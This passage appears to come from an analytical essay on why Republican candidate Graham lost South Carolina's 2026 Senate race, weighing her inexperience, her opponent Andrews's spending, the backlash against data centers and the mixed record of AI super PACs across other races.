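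Trump's endorsement cannot have been the whole problem, because Wilson had it too. Trump first endorsed Wilson's opponent in the primary for governor, Lieutenant Governor Pamela Evette, and then backed both of them in the runoff, which Wilson won with 68.6% of the vote. Wilson had won statewide elections before Trump backed him, while Graham owed Trump her place in the race. Republicans who accepted an endorsement of an experienced candidate may have resented one that put a novice ahead of nine other people.

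Andrews tried to use that resentment. Raw Story reports that her campaign approached supporters of Norman and of David Beasley, a former Republican governor who had become an independent. Beasley then made an ad for her with Jim Hodges, a former Democratic governor. Norman endorsed Graham, but his son spoke warmly of Andrews in public. Andrews also appeared with her Republican father in an ad aimed at people who had been loyal to Lindsey Graham.

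Norman received about 176,000 votes in the runoff. If a quarter of those voters had switched from Graham to Andrews, that would have been just about enough to decide the election. That is a high rate of defection for one group, but some of Norman's voters were among the Republicans with the strongest grievance against Graham. Andrews won Norman's congressional district 48.9% to 48.6%, although it elected a Republican to replace Norman in the House. Graham won Fry's district by eight points. Fry had endorsed her before the runoff and Norman only afterwards, but the districts also differ in many other ways.

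### Andrews's head start

Andrews began more than $5 million of advertising as soon as Graham won the nomination, and for a while most of the race's television ads were hers. Graham was struggling to raise money, and national Republicans were focused on races that looked closer. Voters who knew only Graham's surname probably heard a good deal about her from Andrews first.

Andrews's campaign received a private poll on October 5 that showed her three points ahead. Its strategist, Chas Goldman, told Semafor that the campaign kept this and later polls secret to avoid alarming national Republicans. He gave this account after Andrews had won, when the campaign had reason to make its plan sound clever. Published polls had already shown a close race in September, so Republicans could have seen the danger without her private ones. Still, the money on Graham's side did arrive late, including most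 of the AI industry's.

Andrews's money is also hard to separate from the other explanations, because it paid for the ads about Graham's experience and the website about data centers. An opponent with less money could have made the same arguments but reached far fewer people. Andrews gave Graham some of the credit, telling Semafor in September that she had been "gifted" with "an incredibly weak opponent".

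### Evidence on data centers

No published poll or exit poll seems to have asked South Carolinians whether data centers or the AI industry's spending changed their vote for senator. The argument that AI affected the result therefore rests on national surveys and on Andrews's decision to talk about AI.

Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, the day after the election, that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. That may be true in some places. But Democrats also won where the issue was less prominent, so their wins in places angry about data centers may reflect the party's broader success.

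National surveys suggest that many people disliked AI but few voted on it, at least before the summer. Fortune reported in June that 57% of voters in an NBC News poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen faster than any other issue. The survey also came before the worst of the data center disputes in South Carolina, and a voter who told Blue Rose that the cost of living mattered most might still have blamed data centers for high electricity bills.

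Some voters probably did choose Andrews because of data centers. They would have decided the election only if they made up about one in 23 of Andrews's voters and would all otherwise have voted for Graham. Many of the people who felt most strongly about the issue were probably Democrats already. The AI industry's money also paid for ads that may have won Graham some votes, in which case the backlash would have had to switch more than 46,000 voters to Andrews to produce Graham's margin of defeat. Her experience is a better-supported explanation for a loss of that size, with data centers as a contributing cause.

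The AI money probably mattered less than Graham's position on data centers. If Leading the Future had stayed out of the race, Andrews would still have had video of Graham saying that the state needed data centers, but Andrews couldn't have pointed to the group's spending for Graham.

### The counties

The county results seem like a natural test of this, because only some counties had bitter disputes over data centers. Andrews won two previously Republican counties where residents had objected to proposed projects, York by 3.5 points and Colleton by 4.3. She also won Marion, which also had a dispute, by 27 points, but Marion already voted Democratic. Graham won Spartanburg, where residents had gone to court over a project, by 4.7 points.

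These results offer at most weak support for the data center theory. Andrews won ten of the 31 counties that had been Republican, including York and Colleton, two of the three with these well-known disputes. But three counties are far too few to prove anything, and counties near both York and Colleton moved the same way. Andrews won Chester, next to York, by 6.2 points, and Dorchester and Berkeley, near Colleton, by more than nine.

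York is also in Norman's congressional district. A Republican there who voted for Andrews might have been angry about the data center, about Trump's treatment of Norman, or about neither, and the county total doesn't show which. It also doesn't separate the effect of people who changed their minds from that of people who moved in, stayed home or voted for the first time.

The disputed counties, York and Colleton, could not have decided the election by themselves. Andrews's combined lead there was 4,654 votes, about 5% of her statewide lead. She led by nearly 132,000 votes in Richland and Charleston counties, which contain the state's two best-known cities, while Graham led by about 40,000 in the rest of South Carolina.

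Comparing Graham with Wilson in each county would be a better test. If she fell further behind him in the 13 counties that had imposed moratoriums than elsewhere, that would be weak evidence that the issue hurt her in particular. Those counties may also have differed from the rest in income, growth or loyalty to Norman. And Andrews's message reached people throughout the state, so voters could dislike "Data Center Darline" without living near a proposed data center.

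### The networks' other races

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which used Molly White's tracker. Much of the money went to candidates who were almost certain to win in November, so judging whether it helped requires leaving those seats out.

In *Election results*, a page of her tracker, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and as having a favorite if they rate it likely or solid. South Carolina was competitive by this rule at the end, though it had looked safe when American Mission first spent money for Graham in August.

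After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry super PAC that Leading the Future had copied, said its side had won 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had backed losing candidates. Spending smaller sums on likely winners can still make sense, because it rewards allies and may get their attention later, but those candidates' victories are not evidence that the ads worked.

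Here is how the two AI networks did in the better-documented close races, including some where they spent their money in the primary.

| Race | Network's aim | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,428 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
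| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $259,574 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,426 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,485 | Won |

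The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The list is incomplete, and Buckhout and Marques won the primaries in which the networks supported them. But about 96% of Leading the Future's money in these races went to candidates who lost in November, and more than three quarters of it went to Graham.

Public First also backed three losing or endangered Republicans, so voters do not seem to have punished only the industry's side. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. The party label is the simplest explanation for most of these results. Ricketts was the only network-supported Republican in the table who won in November.

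The pro-AI groups were especially exposed to a bad Republican year. By the end of October they had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to Rouhandeh. About a quarter of the Republican total was for Graham. By his count, Ritchie Torres of New York, whose seat was safe in November, was the only Democrat who had received more than $1 million.

White's overall tally for crypto and AI is worse still. By the morning after the election, White had counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner, and the side that the two industries backed had lost nine of them. The industries had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. But most of the losing money came from crypto, which had put more than $64 million into one Senate race in Ohio. AI groups also lost close races fairly often, but they had spent much less on them.

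Leading the Future could afford its losses, since WIRED reported that it still had just over $20 million after the election.

### The ballot measures

On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These votes are better evidence of what people think about data centers than any Senate race, because people voted on the issue directly, without also weighing a candidate's experience or party.

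The data center votes are weaker evidence about why Graham lost. Opponents tend to organize such votes where people are already upset, so the 41 places may have been more hostile to data centers than average. A Republican can also vote against a data center without helping a Democrat. To vote against Graham for the same reason, that Republican would have had to care more about data centers than about taxes, judges and control of the Senate.

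A Republican could also campaign against the AI industry while staying in the party. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race in June after months of attacking AI super PACs and defying the Trump administration over AI safety, Axios reported. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. The attacks evidently did not stop Utah Republicans from supporting him, though his victory does not prove that the attacks helped.

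### How the industry and its critics judged the money

A month before the election, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working. The remark was in the news by October 5, and Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated it as an admission of failure. It was awkward for Altman because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, but it also put some distance between the company and an unpopular cause. The Leading the Future network nevertheless spent most of its money for Graham after October 5.

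Altman was speaking before Graham's defeat, so he could not have been talking about it. He posted about the results afterwards. In *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results*, Tangermann (2026) thought Altman was struggling to make sense of them.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", in a statement that Stan reported on November 5. Leading the Future had done badly, but Public First had also lost several races and is not known to have spent anything against Graham. The results did hurt the industry's plans in Congress, because Democrats had won control of both chambers and were generally more skeptical of data centers than Republicans. Andrews still had no known position on federal preemption.

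Leading the Future does not appear to have commented publicly on Graham's defeat. It was also quiet after Bores lost in New York, and one critic told Axios in June that the network had not celebrated because it knew it was not responsible. Both sides in South Carolina would have done well to be as cautious about the effect of the industry's money, which did not save Graham but may not have hurt her much either.

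Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028 (Spicer, 2026). He was writing about the party as a whole.
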